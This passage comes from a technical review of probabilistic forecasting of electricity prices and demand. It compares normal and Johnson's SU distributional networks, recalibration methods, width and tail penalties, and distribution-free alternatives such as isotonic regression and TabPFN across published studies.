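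A simpler benchmark in the same study supports this. It adds a symmetric conformal interval, whose width does not depend on the day's inputs, to a network that forecasts only one number for each hour. Its pinball loss was lower than the corrected normal network's in all six Italian zones but clearly higher in Germany, at 1.549 compared with 1.480 for the corrected normal and 1.450 for the corrected JSU.

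The ranking of the two distributions can also depend on the level. In Sardinia, the normal had a better interval score than the JSU at the 80% level, both before correction (27.92 against 28.46) and after it (27.55 against 28.21), although its average pinball loss was higher. The study covers only the 10% to 90% quantiles, so it does not show how well the corrections work further out in the tails.

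### Rare prices need more than a shift

Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, applied a rolling correction to forecasts of British day-ahead prices for 2025. Their recurrent network forecast quantiles directly. Its 80% intervals covered 77.8% of prices before the correction and 80.1% after it. A correction estimated once, on the second half of 2024, raised coverage too far, to 84.8%. Coverage of the 90% intervals was already close, at 89.5%, and the rolling correction brought it to 90.0%. But the rolling correction made the interval score slightly worse at both levels, raising it from 51.2 to 51.7 for the 90% intervals.

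The correction pooled the errors from all 24 hours, so it applied the same shift to every hour. The original 90% intervals contained only 12% of the 52 prices above £200, and the corrected ones contained 19%. Combining the network with a quantile regression forest, which builds its forecasts from past prices in similar conditions, raised this to 65% with nearly the same average width as the uncorrected network. Selecting prices for being high biases coverage, but the interval score over all hours also improved a lot, to 44.1. Here the forecasts needed better information about when spikes were likely, which shifting the quantiles could not provide.

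Quantile recalibration changes the forecast probabilities instead of the prices. If 8% of recent PITs were below 0.05, it assigns a probability of 8% to prices below the old 5% quantile. The new 5% quantile is therefore lower, and the shift in euros is larger on days when the forecast is wide.

In *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, Wessel and Allen (2026) tested this on JSU networks for German prices in 2019 and 2020, again with a 182-day window. The uncorrected forecasts were well calibrated overall and gave negative prices roughly the right total probability, but they overstated how far below zero prices would fall. Ordinary recalibration did not reduce the calibration error among negative prices, which went from 0.061 to 0.064. This error is the sum of squared gaps between the observed and ideal PIT distributions.

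Wessel and Allen's method splits prices into five groups, one for negative prices and four for the rest. It recalibrates the forecast separately within each group and then rescales the groups' probabilities to match how often each occurs. This cut the error for negative prices to 0.005 but raised the CRPS by 1.9%, from 2.65 to 2.70. The method also needs enough past cases in every group. At the rates in their data, six months contain only about 80 to 150 hours with negative prices.

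### Training for the tail

Wessel and colleagues instead changed the loss that their wind-speed models minimise. They forecast three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations. Their threshold for extreme wind was 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of observations exceeded. To the usual CRPS, they added one of three terms:

- overall miscalibration, the average distance between the sorted PITs and evenly spaced values
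- tail miscalibration, the same distance for the excess PITs, after multiplying them by the occurrence ratio
- a threshold-weighted CRPS, which integrates the squared gap only over wind speeds above the threshold

The first two describe a whole set of forecasts, so calculating them requires more than a single forecast and outcome. They are zero, apart from sampling noise, when the network forecasts the true distribution. Adding them therefore does not move the best solution if the distribution family includes the true distribution, but otherwise it changes which compromise the training reaches.

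The table shows the change from ordinary CRPS training when the added term has a weight of 5, for a simple regression and for the average of 100 networks. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Overall miscalibration | +10% | −17% | +0.3% |
| Regression | Tail miscalibration | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
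| Regression | Weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Network | Overall miscalibration | +59% | −41% | +0.1% |
| Network | Tail miscalibration | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Network | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |

In the regression, the tail term made the forecasts too wide overall. The 187% rise in overall miscalibration looks worse than it is because the initial value was small, but the CRPS also got worse. For the networks, the weighted CRPS worked far better than penalising tail miscalibration directly. The direct penalty helped the networks with the worst tails and slightly harmed some that were already good, so the average barely changed. Both terms greatly reduced the differences in tail calibration between the 100 networks, so the result of a single training run depends less on chance.

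Both models use a normal distribution cut off at zero. It has a single scale parameter for the middle and the tail, so a change that improves one can easily harm the other. A JSU network could in principle adjust δ instead, with less harm to the middle, but the study did not test this.

### Training for sharpness

Baran and Mihalina added a penalty for width. For normal forecasts of temperature at 122 European stations, they minimised

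CRPS + 0.006 × (width of the central 96.2% interval).

The penalty was meant to improve the centre of the network's forecasts so that the intervals could be narrower. Five set-ups were trained on data from 2017 and tested on data from 2018, and each averaged the parameters of five or ten networks.

| Set-up | Change in width | Coverage | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small network for all cases | −12.5% | 93.6% → 91.4% | 1.0198 → 0.9931 |
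| One larger network for all cases | −10.1% | 94.4% → 92.2% | 0.9485 → 0.9429 |
| One network per lead time | −8.2% | 94.1% → 92.2% | 0.9645 → 0.9642 |
| Retrained daily on the last 40 days | −10.0% | 96.2% → 94.5% | 1.0092 → 1.0036 |
| One network per station | −8.6% | 93.6% → 91.7% | 0.9570 → 0.9563 |

The penalty made the forecasts sharper without worsening the CRPS, but calibration got worse. Baran and Mihalina describe the loss of coverage as about 2%, but the share of temperatures outside the interval rose by between 30% and 46%. Four of the five set-ups already had too little coverage before the penalty.

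The penalty accounts for most of the narrowing. If the errors are normal and the predicted centre is already perfect, the standard deviation that minimises the penalised loss is 8% too small. The 96.2% interval then covers about 94.2%, a drop close to those in the table, while the expected CRPS rises by only 0.2%. An unchanged CRPS is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts became sharper without losing calibration.

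It is fairer to compare the intervals after widening the penalised ones to match the coverage of the originals. By a rough calculation that assumes normal errors, the penalised intervals would still be 1.5% to 6% narrower, so some improvement was real. Part of that improvement may come from differences in how well the networks were trained. In four set-ups, the penalised network also had a lower CRPS on the training data, which could not happen if the unpenalised network had fully minimised the CRPS.

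The penalty would be riskier with a JSU output, because the network could narrow its 90% intervals simply by making the tails heavier.

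## Tests of normal against Johnson's SU on real data

Marcjasz and colleagues changed the output distribution of a network forecasting German prices but kept the data, candidate inputs and search procedure the same. Two studies from 2026 make the same kind of comparison with regressions, one for Spanish prices and one for electricity demand. JSU did better than the normal on prices, but the choice of distribution made almost no difference on demand.

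### German prices in 2019 and 2020

The test covers the same 554 days in 2019 and 2020 that Brusaferri and colleagues used. The market was calm by current standards, with prices averaging €34 per megawatt-hour and staying between −€90 and €200 from the end of 2018 to the end of 2020. For each distribution family, Marcjasz and colleagues ran four hyperparameter searches, retrained the four resulting networks daily, and combined their forecasts in two ways, by averaging quantiles and by averaging probabilities.

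They also tested the naive benchmark and two methods that start from point forecasts, made by either a linear regression with an L1 penalty or ordinary neural networks. A quantile regression on the previous 182 days then turns either the four separate point forecasts or their average into percentiles. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 24 hours passed the Kupiec test of coverage.

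| Method | MAE | RMSE | Average pinball loss | 50% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 9.336 | 14.358 | 3.585 | 21 | 23 |
| Linear, separate forecasts | 4.161 | 6.676 | 1.575 | 10 | 8 |
| Linear, averaged forecast | 4.285 | 6.788 | 1.662 | 6 | 3 |
| Point networks, separate forecasts | 3.668 | 5.845 | 1.399 | 6 | 10 |
| Point networks, averaged forecast | 3.670 | 5.821 | 1.412 | 9 | 8 |
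| Normal, probability averaging | 3.663 | 5.962 | 1.351 | 2 | 6 |
| Normal, quantile averaging | 3.670 | 5.962 | 1.348 | 13 | 20 |
| JSU, probability averaging | 3.542 | 6.146 | 1.304 | 1 | 4 |
| JSU, quantile averaging | 3.564 | 6.174 | 1.299 | 14 | 13 |

With quantile averaging, the JSU's pinball loss was 3.6% lower than the normal's. In a Diebold–Mariano test, the JSU forecasts were significantly better than those of every other method. *Deep learning in point, probabilistic and ensemble forecasting of electricity prices* (Marcjasz, 2023) reprints the journal version of the study, which has the same accuracy and coverage figures as the preprint but adds a statistical test on raw prices and a trading simulation.

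Most of the JSU's 3.6% advantage in pinball loss comes from better medians. Its mean absolute error, which scores only the median, was 2.9% lower than the normal's. Dividing each method's pinball loss by its mean absolute error reduces the JSU's advantage to 0.8%.

The test on raw prices also suggests that shape alone has a small effect on the CRPS. For four selected hours, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distribution functions, rejected the normal fit to the 2015–2018 prices but not the JSU fit. Yet the JSU fits improved the CRPS by only 1.0% to 1.3% over the normal fits.

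The better medians probably come from the training loss, since the JSU loss limits the influence of price spikes. The ordinary point networks, which Marcjasz and colleagues trained on absolute error, had an averaged error of 3.610, about midway between 3.670 for the normal and 3.564 for the JSU. A forecaster could therefore get roughly half of the improvement in the median by changing the loss, without using a JSU.

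The JSU's higher root mean squared error seems to come from a few unstable networks. Nitka and Weron (2023), in *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, reused the same forecasts and reported each network separately. Root mean squared errors ranged from 6.08 to 6.45 for the four normal networks and from 6.27 to 7.72 for the JSU networks. When Nitka and Weron added the two linear forecasts to each average, the JSU combination's error fell to 5.77, below the normal combination's 5.96. Adding two weaker forecasts should not have reversed the order if JSU networks were generally poor at forecasting the mean.

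### How much of the gap could be luck

The individual pinball losses in Nitka and Weron's study make the comparison look much less certain.

| Family | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Mean of the four | After quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.414 | 1.535 | 1.420 | 1.422 | 1.448 | 1.348 |
| JSU | 1.487 | 1.444 | 1.499 | 1.374 | 1.451 | 1.299 |

Before averaging, the normal and JSU networks are tied. The best and worst networks within each family differ by about 9%, much more than the 3.6% difference between the combined forecasts. In the 16 possible pairings of a normal network with a JSU network, the JSU network scores better in only seven. A researcher who trained one network per family could easily have concluded that the normal was better.

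Averaging reduced the loss by 10.5% for the JSU and 6.9% for the normal. The pinball loss of an averaged quantile is never higher than the average of the separate losses, and averaging helps more when the networks err in different directions. The JSU's extra parameters are hard to estimate, so its networks may make larger individual errors that cancel when combined. This would explain why the JSU has an advantage only after averaging, but four networks per family are too few to confirm it.

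The Diebold–Mariano test treats the eight trained networks as fixed, so it does not account for chance variation between searches. A rough calculation can include this variation. If a combined score varied between sets of searches as much as the mean of its four members' scores, the difference of 0.049 between the families would have a standard error of about 0.04. This probably overstates the uncertainty, because averaging also removes some of the differences between networks. Even so, the German result alone is weak evidence for a gap of exactly this size.

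Its direction is more certain. Nitka and Weron tried six ways of combining the networks, some with additional forecasts and some with weights based on past performance, and the JSU version won each time, by 2.7% to 4.0%. These combinations all contain the same eight networks, so they are not independent evidence. Brusaferri and colleagues provide better evidence because they trained their networks separately. Their JSU forecasts also had a lower loss than their normal ones in Germany and all six Italian zones. The Italian zones have related prices, so these are not seven independent confirmations, but luck in one set of searches cannot explain why JSU did better in both studies.

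### Coverage

The coverage results do not favour the JSU overall. With quantile averaging, its 50% intervals passed the Kupiec test for 14 hours of the day, compared with 13 for the normal. Its 90% intervals passed for 13 hours, compared with 20 for the normal. The naive benchmark had the most passes at both levels.

A difference of about one percentage point in coverage could explain why 20 hours passed rather than 13. If every hour had the same true coverage, 13 would typically pass at about 87.6%, just above the test's lower limit, and 20 at about 88.7%. Intervals that were slightly too wide would show a similar effect at the upper limit.

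The pass counts also do not show whether the failed intervals were too wide or too narrow. Brusaferri and colleagues' JSU intervals were too narrow on the same days, but their networks had different settings, so Marcjasz and colleagues' intervals may have failed for another reason.

How the networks were combined affected coverage more than the choice between the normal and the JSU did. Switching from quantile to probability averaging reduced the number of coverage tests the JSU passed from 14 to 1 at the 50% level and from 13 to 4 at the 90% level. With the same switch, the normal passed 11 fewer tests at the 50% level and 14 fewer at the 90% level. Many intervals probably became too wide, although the pinball loss barely changed.

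Marcjasz and colleagues do not report average interval widths, so their study does not show which family was sharper.

### Trading with the forecasts

The journal version adds a simulation of a battery owner who buys electricity in a cheap hour and sells it in a later, expensive one. The owner chooses the two hours by their median forecasts and sets price limits from the prediction intervals. With a 90% interval, the buying limit is the 95% quantile for the cheap hour, and the selling limit is the 5% quantile for the expensive hour. The owner places both orders only if trading at these limits would be profitable after energy losses of 10% in charging and 10% in discharging.

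Nitka and Weron corrected an error in the trading software, which changed the profits slightly. The table shows their corrected profits for quantile averaging, in euros over the 554 days.

| Interval | Total profit, normal | Total profit, JSU | Profit per transaction, normal | Profit per transaction, JSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6,544 | 10,189 | 13.25 | 13.96 |
| 80% | 10,120 | 11,715 | 11.85 | 12.33 |
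| 70% | 11,322 | 12,106 | 11.65 | 11.91 |
| 60% | 11,710 | 12,186 | 11.46 | 11.81 |
| 50% | 11,772 | 12,122 | 11.32 | 11.57 |

With 90% intervals, trading on the JSU forecasts earned the owner 56% more than trading on the normal ones, but with 50% intervals it earned only 3% more. The gap was larger with 90% intervals because the owner made about 730 transactions using the JSU forecasts and about 490 using the normal ones, out of a possible 1,108. These counts come from dividing total profit by profit per transaction.

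Narrower intervals alone would also lead to more trades, but usually less profitable ones. Interpolating between the normal's results at 90% and 80% gives a profit of about €12.3 per transaction at 730 transactions. The JSU made €13.96 per transaction, so its forecasts must also have been better for identifying good trades. Skew is a plausible reason. If the price in the expensive hour is skewed to the right, its 5% quantile is closer to the median than a symmetric forecast would put it, and the owner can see that a trade is safe.

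Profit is a noisy measure of forecast quality, though. In a version of the strategy that used only the medians and set no price limits, the linear method with a pinball loss of 1.662 earned the most, €12,003. The JSU earned €11,750 and the normal €10,723. With perfect knowledge of the prices, the strategy would have earned €13,587.

The abstract by Marcjasz and colleagues reports a profit per transaction 8% above the benchmarks. That figure comes from trading on the 90% intervals of the JSU forecasts with probability averaging, which earned €14.92 per transaction, against €13.77 for the best benchmark. The same forecasts passed the coverage test for that interval for only four hours of the day.

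### Spanish prices

Since individual networks vary so much, a regression can compare the distribution families more cleanly. Ciarreta and colleagues forecast Spanish day-ahead prices for 2022 to 2024 with GAMLSS models. They fitted a separate model for each hour, using the previous two years of data. The inputs included past prices, forecasts of demand, wind and solar generation, and indicators for events such as the war in Ukraine.

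They compared the normal distribution with three versions of the JSU, all with location and scale that depend on the inputs. The first keeps both shape parameters constant, the second also lets the skew vary with the inputs, and the third lets all four parameters vary.

They also included the sinh-arcsinh distribution with constant shape parameters. In their version, with z = (y − μ)/σ, the quantity

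r = ½[exp(τ asinh z) − exp(−ν asinh z)]

follows a standard normal distribution. If ν and τ are both 1, r equals z and the distribution is normal. A value of ν below 1 makes the left tail heavier than normal, and a value above 1 makes it lighter. The parameter τ does the same for the right tail. Far enough out, the density always falls faster than a JSU's.

Two bad forecasts distort the published averages. For the third hour of the day, the JSU with constant shape has a mean absolute error of 71.04, while the other models have errors of about 13. The reported uncertainty of that error, 58.23, nearly equals the excess, as it would if a single enormous error had caused both. The losses at all four quantiles fit the same explanation. On one day, the model must have placed the whole distribution roughly €60,000 too high. Similarly, the JSU with varying skew seems to have placed one forecast for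 the eighth hour about €7,000 too low.

These look like failures to fit the location, not the tails. A simple check against the auction's limits of −€500 and €4,000 would have caught both. The table gives the average losses over all 24 hours, and then my recalculation without the third and eighth hours.

| Measure | Normal | JSU, constant shape | JSU, varying skew | JSU, all four varying | Sinh-arcsinh |
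|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 19.44 / 19.77 | 21.89 / 19.76 | 19.70 / 19.73 | 19.39 / 19.67 | 19.34 / 19.64 |
| Pinball loss, 1% | 1.87 / 1.93 | 3.53 / 1.21 | 1.20 / 1.23 | 1.13 / 1.15 | 1.24 / 1.27 |
| Pinball loss, 5% | 3.92 / 4.00 | 5.95 / 3.72 | 3.67 / 3.74 | 3.53 / 3.59 | 3.86 / 3.94 |
| Pinball loss, 95% | 3.41 / 3.48 | 3.85 / 3.81 | 3.99 / 3.81 | 3.41 / 3.46 | 4.01 / 4.11 |
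| Pinball loss, 99% | 1.55 / 1.60 | 1.38 / 1.39 | 1.63 / 1.39 | 1.29 / 1.31 | 1.42 / 1.45 |

The JSU with four varying parameters has the lowest loss at every quantile, though it ties with the normal at 95% in the published averages. Once the results are known, removing the two hours is useful for diagnosis, but it would not rank the models fairly because a forecaster has to accept the errors that failed fits cause.

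The recalculated figures separate the effect of the family from the effect of letting its shape vary. At the 1% quantile, replacing the normal with a constant-shape JSU cuts the loss by 37%, and letting the shape vary raises the reduction to 40%. At the 95% quantile, the constant-shape JSU is 9% worse than the normal, and the JSU matches the normal only if its shape varies. The sinh-arcsinh distribution is also much better than the normal at 1% but worse at 95%.

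The normal is weak at low prices mainly in the middle of the day. Its loss at the 1% quantile is 3.40 for the eleventh hour (10:00 to 11:00). If every price were above the quantile, the loss would be one hundredth of the average distance between them, so that distance would have to be €340. This is implausible for prices that rarely went above a few hundred euros. Most of the loss must therefore come from prices below the quantile, which means that the normal gave too little probability to sudden drops.

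Despite the tie at 95%, the results differ greatly between hours. The normal has a lower loss than the fully varying JSU in every hour from the thirteenth to the nineteenth. In the twentieth hour, during the evening peak, its loss is 8.45, compared with 5.51 for the JSU. The gap in that hour is larger at the 99% quantile, where the normal's loss is 5.79 and the JSU's is 2.41.

Diebold–Mariano tests favour the fully varying JSU over the normal at the 1%, 5% and 99% quantiles, with p-values below 0.001, but not at the 95% quantile, where the p-value is 0.90. The published uncertainties appear to treat errors from different hours of the same day as independent. If the tests do the same, their p-values may be too small, but the differences of 40% at the 1% quantile and 17% at the 99% quantile are too large to dismiss for that reason.

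The median errors in Spain are nearly equal, unlike in the German study. The JSU's advantage is almost entirely in the tails. Ciarreta and colleagues do not report coverage, interval widths or scores for the middle of the distribution, so the results do not show how the families compare there.

### Electricity demand

*From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions* (Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron, 2026) compares the two families on demand in Germany, Poland and New England. The test covers the 1,831 days from 27 December 2020 to the end of 2025. The models are also GAMLSS, with a separate model for each hour, trained on about four years of data. Their main input is a demand forecast, either the grid operator's published forecast or a version of it corrected by L1-penalised regression. The other inputs are past demand, forecast temperature and the day of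 the week.

The comparison included the normal, the JSU and Student's t, a symmetric distribution with three parameters, for location, scale and tail weight. The density of Student's t falls as a power of the distance from the centre, so its far tails are even heavier than a JSU's. It approaches the normal as its tail parameter, the degrees of freedom, grows.

Student's t has heavy tails but no skew, so it can help to show which of the two gives a JSU its advantage. In the price forecasts of Brusaferri and colleagues, the t network's loss before correction was only about 0.3% higher than the JSU's, averaged across the seven markets. Most of the JSU's improvement over the normal at the deciles they scored therefore did not require skew.

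For demand, neither extra skew nor heavier tails made much difference. The table shows the average pinball loss over 99 percentiles, in megawatts, for models that take the corrected demand forecast as input. The first number is for models in which only the location varies, and the second is for models in which the scale varies too.

| Market | Normal | Student's t | JSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 488.2 / 484.6 | 487.9 / 484.7 | 488.7 / 485.9 |
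| Poland | 118.7 / 119.1 | 118.9 / 119.2 | 119.3 / 119.4 |
| New England | 54.4 / 53.7 | 53.9 / 53.4 | 54.0 / 53.5 |

With a varying scale, the JSU is 0.3% worse than the normal in Germany and Poland and 0.4% better in New England. The families are just as close when the loss is averaged over only the ten lowest and ten highest percentiles. In Germany, this average is 195.2 for the normal, 195.4 for Student's t and 195.5 for the JSU. Chęć and colleagues found some statistically significant differences in these outer percentiles, but no family was best in every market. They also let the shape parameters depend on the inputs and found no improvement.

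Other choices mattered more than the choice between the normal and Johnson's SU. For the normal with a varying scale, using the corrected demand forecast instead of the grid operator's reduced the loss by 5% in Poland, 8% in Germany and 12% in New England. Letting the scale vary reduced the normal's loss in the outer percentiles by 2% in Germany and 5% in New England. Chęć and colleagues do not report coverage, so the families' nearly equal scores do not prove that they are equally well calibrated.

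### Why prices and demand might differ

The shape of the errors is the most likely explanation. Demand is the sum of many small decisions, and errors in such sums are often close to normal. As Marcjasz explains, the price depends on which power plant is needed to meet demand. The costs of successive plants rise unevenly. Suppose a demand forecast is equally likely to be 2 gigawatts too low or too high. On a winter evening when supply is tight, 2 extra gigawatts might raise the price by €60, while 2 fewer might lower it by only €15. A symmetric error in demand produces a right-skewed error in the price.

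The published errors allow a rough test of this idea. For normal errors with constant variance, the root mean squared error is 1.25 times the mean absolute error, and heavier tails raise the ratio. The table compares this ratio for point forecasts with the change in pinball loss when a JSU replaces the normal. The demand results are for models with a varying scale, and the price results are for networks with quantile averaging.

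| Data | RMSE divided by MAE | Change in loss with JSU |
|---|---|---|
| German demand | 1.33 | +0.3% |
| Polish demand | 1.33 | +0.3% |
| New England demand | 1.45 | −0.4% |
| German prices, 2019–2020 | 1.62 | −3.6% |

The JSU does better where the errors have heavier tails, but four cases are too few to establish a rule. The ratio also rises when calm and volatile days are pooled. New England shows this effect, since the JSU's loss there is 0.8% below the normal's when only the location varies, but only 0.4% below when the scale can vary too. The standardised errors of the normal models would be a better test.

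The type of model could also matter, since the German price study used networks and the demand study used regressions, but regressions favour the JSU on prices too. In *Online Distributional Regression*, regressions on German prices from 2019 and 2020 had a 1.7% lower CRPS with the JSU when the location and scale varied. The Spanish study found much larger gains in the tails. Networks may still account for part of the German result, particularly the better medians, which the Spanish study did not find.

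The JSU did not become more useful for forecasting demand when the inputs were less accurate. The demand study repeated its comparison with the grid operator's less accurate forecasts as inputs, and the families remained almost tied, with German losses of 525.8 for the normal, 526.5 for Student's t and 528.0 for the JSU. This is evidence against the possibility that the families perform so similarly because good inputs leave little uncertainty for them to describe.

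Some of the contrast comes from the different scores used. The largest JSU gains in Spain are at the 1% and 99% quantiles, while the demand study averages losses over either all 99 percentiles or the outermost 20. A difference confined to the most extreme quantiles would be hard to see in those averages. Reporting the 1% and 99% losses separately would show whether the demand forecasts have such a difference.

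The Spanish prices also cover an unusually unstable period. The first forecasts, for early 2022, come from models trained on data from 2020 and 2021, before the war in Ukraine pushed prices up. Heavy tails can protect a forecast against changes that its inputs do not capture, so the JSU's advantage might be smaller in a stable market. Separate scores for 2022, 2023 and 2024 would test this, but Ciarreta and colleagues report only averages over the three years.

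The cost of generation may also explain why a varying shape helped with prices but not with demand. On the winter evening above, a surprise is more likely to send the price far up than far down. On a sunny Sunday with surplus solar power, a sharp fall to zero or below may be the larger risk. The direction of the skew then depends on the weather and demand forecasts, and a constant parameter cannot represent that change. The raw Spanish prices are consistent with this, since their skewness ranges from 1.86 for the twentieth hour in 2022 to −1.09 for the twenty-third hour in 2023. But raw prices also reflect changes in the expected price, so PIT histograms grouped by predicted skew would be a better test.

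## Johnson's SU networks against methods that assume no fixed distribution

A JSU distribution cannot have two peaks or tails lighter than a normal distribution's, and any four-parameter family will miss some shapes. Several methods avoid this problem by estimating quantiles or probabilities directly. Some of them forecast electricity prices much better than JSU networks, mainly because they predict the centre of the distribution more accurately rather than because they allow more shapes.

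### How the alternatives work

A quantile network outputs a set of quantiles, such as 19 levels from 5% to 95%, and training minimises the sum of their pinball losses. The quantiles can cross, so that the 40% quantile is above the 45% quantile, for example. Brettin and Zanna (2026), in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, add the size of every crossing to the loss. On one artificial dataset, this reduced the share of forecasts with a crossing from over 25% to under 3%. Making the network output positive steps between successive quantiles rules out crossings, but it gave less accurate quantiles in their tests.

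A quantile network also gives no information beyond its outermost quantiles. Adding a 99% quantile helps only if the training data contain enough extreme prices to estimate it. A JSU network estimates δ from all the prices, which ties the tails to the middle of the distribution. This makes the tail estimate more stable, but wrong if the real tails do not follow the JSU formula.

Hanus and Baruník (2025), in *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, choose 31 price thresholds for each hour of the day, at quantiles of past prices from 1% to 99%, and train a network to output the probability that the price will be at or below each one. The loss is the average log score of these 31 yes-or-no forecasts, plus a penalty if a higher threshold gets a lower probability. The distribution can take any shape between the thresholds. But if prices rise above the highest threshold,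 the network's output cannot show whether the likely price is €400 or €800, whereas a JSU network can shift the location of its distribution.

Other methods start from a point forecast m. Quantile regression models each quantile as a + bm, fitting a and b separately for each one by minimising the pinball loss over recent days. If b is larger for the 95% quantile than for the 5% quantile, the interval between them widens as the forecast price rises.

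Isotonic distributional regression assumes only that a higher point forecast means a higher distribution. Suppose the forecasts on four past days were €40, €60, €80 and €100, and the prices were €45, €90, €70 and €110. To find the probability of a price of €75 or less, the method marks each past price 1 if it was €75 or less and 0 otherwise, which gives 1, 0, 1, 0. These values should never rise as the forecast rises, so the method replaces the middle two with their average, giving 1, ½, ½, 0. A new forecast of €90 is halfway between €80 and €100, so its probability is ¼. Repeating this for every threshold gives the full distribution. All the probability is on past prices, so in this example a price above €110 has a probability of zero.

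TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, is a neural network trained on artificial tables of data. Each table came from a different randomly chosen process, and the network learned to predict a missing value from the other rows. To forecast a price, the user supplies the inputs and prices of past days, plus tomorrow's inputs. The network returns a probability for each of a fixed set of price bins in a single pass, without further training.

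### The energy crisis

*Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, a 2024 study by Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron, tested JSU networks on German and Spanish prices from June 2019 to the end of 2023. Daily retraining updated the networks' weights but kept the hyperparameters that Marcjasz and colleagues had chosen on German data from 2015 to 2018.

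The competing methods all started from linear regressions with an L1 penalty. Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron converted the point forecasts into distributions by quantile regression, isotonic regression and conformal prediction, and then averaged the three distribution functions. They also tried adding normal errors to the point forecasts, with a standard deviation estimated from recent days. The table shows the average pinball loss, which is half the CRPS, for Germany.

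| Method | June 2019–2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal errors | 1.408 | 4.370 | 10.878 | 4.641 |
| Linear, quantile regression | 1.350 | 4.189 | 10.651 | 4.422 |
| Linear, conformal prediction | 1.369 | 4.399 | 10.864 | 4.582 |
| Linear, isotonic regression | 1.422 | 4.389 | 10.926 | 4.336 |
| Average of the last three | 1.310 | 3.970 | 10.199 | 4.215 |
| JSU networks | 1.342 | 5.395 | 13.375 | 5.265 |

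The JSU networks were only 2% behind the best combination in the first period, but 36% behind in 2021, 31% in 2022 and 25% in 2023. In Spain the gap was about 20% in 2021 and 2022 but almost disappeared in 2023, when the losses were 4.379 and 4.369.

The pattern was stronger in the tails. Over the ten lowest and ten highest percentiles, the German JSU networks had the lowest loss in the first period, at 0.555 compared with 0.575 for the combination, although this difference was not statistically significant. In 2021 their loss was 2.763, while the combination's was 1.654.

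The choice of distribution family cannot explain most of this failure, because even a linear forecast with normal errors did better than the JSU networks in all three later years. More likely, the networks adapted too slowly. They were trained on four years of prices, so when prices rose in late 2021, most of their training data still came from the earlier period of lower prices. The linear method averages four regressions, two of which use only the last 56 or 84 days. It also compresses extreme prices with the asinh function before fitting, and estimates the errors from the last 28 to 182 days.

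The linear method was also faster. The combination took about three hours to produce all the forecasts for one market, while the JSU networks took a little over six, not counting the weeks that a new hyperparameter search would need.

### A network with no family has the same problem

Hanus and Baruník ran their threshold networks and the JSU networks on the same German data. The table again shows the average pinball loss, with both methods averaged over four runs.

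| Method | June 2019–2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSU networks | 1.329 | 5.691 | 13.521 | 5.260 |
| Threshold networks | 1.374 | 5.551 | 13.475 | 5.240 |
| One network of each type, averaged | 1.320 | 4.776 | 13.100 | 5.200 |
| Linear, quantile regression | 1.352 | 4.189 | 10.651 | 4.422 |

Removing the JSU assumption made little difference. The threshold networks were 3% worse than the JSU networks in the calm period, 2.5% better in 2021, and almost equal after that. The 2.5% gain may be chance, because the JSU loss for 2021 is 5% higher here than in the 2024 study, which used the same hyperparameters and data.

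The paper's abstract describes the threshold network as more accurate than the leading benchmarks, but linear quantile regression beat it in every period. Both kinds of network use a long training window and settings chosen before the crisis, so slow adaptation could explain both results. Hanus and Baruník also suggest that their price thresholds lag behind a rising market.

Averaging one JSU network with one threshold network gave a lower loss than averaging four of either type. This would make sense if the two types make different errors. However, Hanus and Baruník describe each of the two networks as the best of its four runs. If they selected the networks by test score, hindsight accounts for part of the gain.

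### Does yearly retuning solve it?

Lipiecki and Weron tested the JSU networks on Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025, repeating the hyperparameter search every year. The table gives the full CRPS, followed by the mean absolute error of the median. Mitra is another pretrained network for tabular data, but it produces only point forecasts, so Lipiecki and Weron added conformal intervals to it and to the linear regression. Chronos-2 and Moirai-2 are pretrained time-series networks that output quantiles.

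| Method | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 9.15 / 12.59 | 9.61 / 13.25 | 8.15 / 11.18 |
| JSU networks | 10.70 / 14.58 | 10.96 / 14.97 | 9.30 / 12.66 |
| Chronos-2 | 11.80 / 16.13 | 10.74 / 14.76 | 9.46 / 12.94 |
| Mitra, conformal | 12.08 / 15.69 | 11.33 / 14.78 | 9.66 / 12.64 |
| Linear, conformal | 12.23 / 15.93 | 11.44 / 14.86 | 10.06 / 13.33 |
| Moirai-2 | 16.20 / 21.84 | 13.37 / 18.21 | 11.33 / 15.33 |

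The JSU networks now had a lower CRPS than the linear method in all three markets, by 12.5% in Germany, 4% in Poland and 8% in Spain. In the 2024 study, their German loss for 2021 to 2023 was 21% higher than that of the linear method with conformal prediction.

The new networks must have forecast much better during the crisis. The old ones had an average CRPS of €16.0 in Germany from 2021 to 2023. If the new ones had the same average in those years, they would have needed an average of only €2.7 in 2024 and 2025 to reach their five-year average of €10.70. The old networks scored about that in the calm market of 2019 and 2020, but such a score is implausible for 2025, when prices were much higher and more variable.

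The improvement may not come from retuning, though, because Lipiecki and Weron also changed the networks' inputs and training, dropped batch normalisation, and combined the four networks differently. The 2024 study averaged the networks' probabilities, while the new one averages the middle two of the four values for each quantile, so a single network with extremely wide tails has little effect on the combined forecast.

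The linear benchmark also changed, as its longest training window fell from four years to three and Lipiecki and Weron used conformal prediction alone instead of the stronger combination. In the 2024 study, the combination's loss for Germany was 6% to 10% lower than conformal prediction's in 2021 to 2023. Isolating the effect of retuning would require running the new networks twice on the same days, once with yearly searches and once with the settings from the first search.

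### Why TabPFN does better

TabPFN-3's CRPS was 12% to 15% lower than that of the JSU networks, a statistically significant difference at the 1% level in every market. Both used the same inputs and the same 1,449 past days, so neither extra data nor a shorter window explains TabPFN-3's advantage. Its training data were entirely artificial, so it cannot have memorised the test prices.

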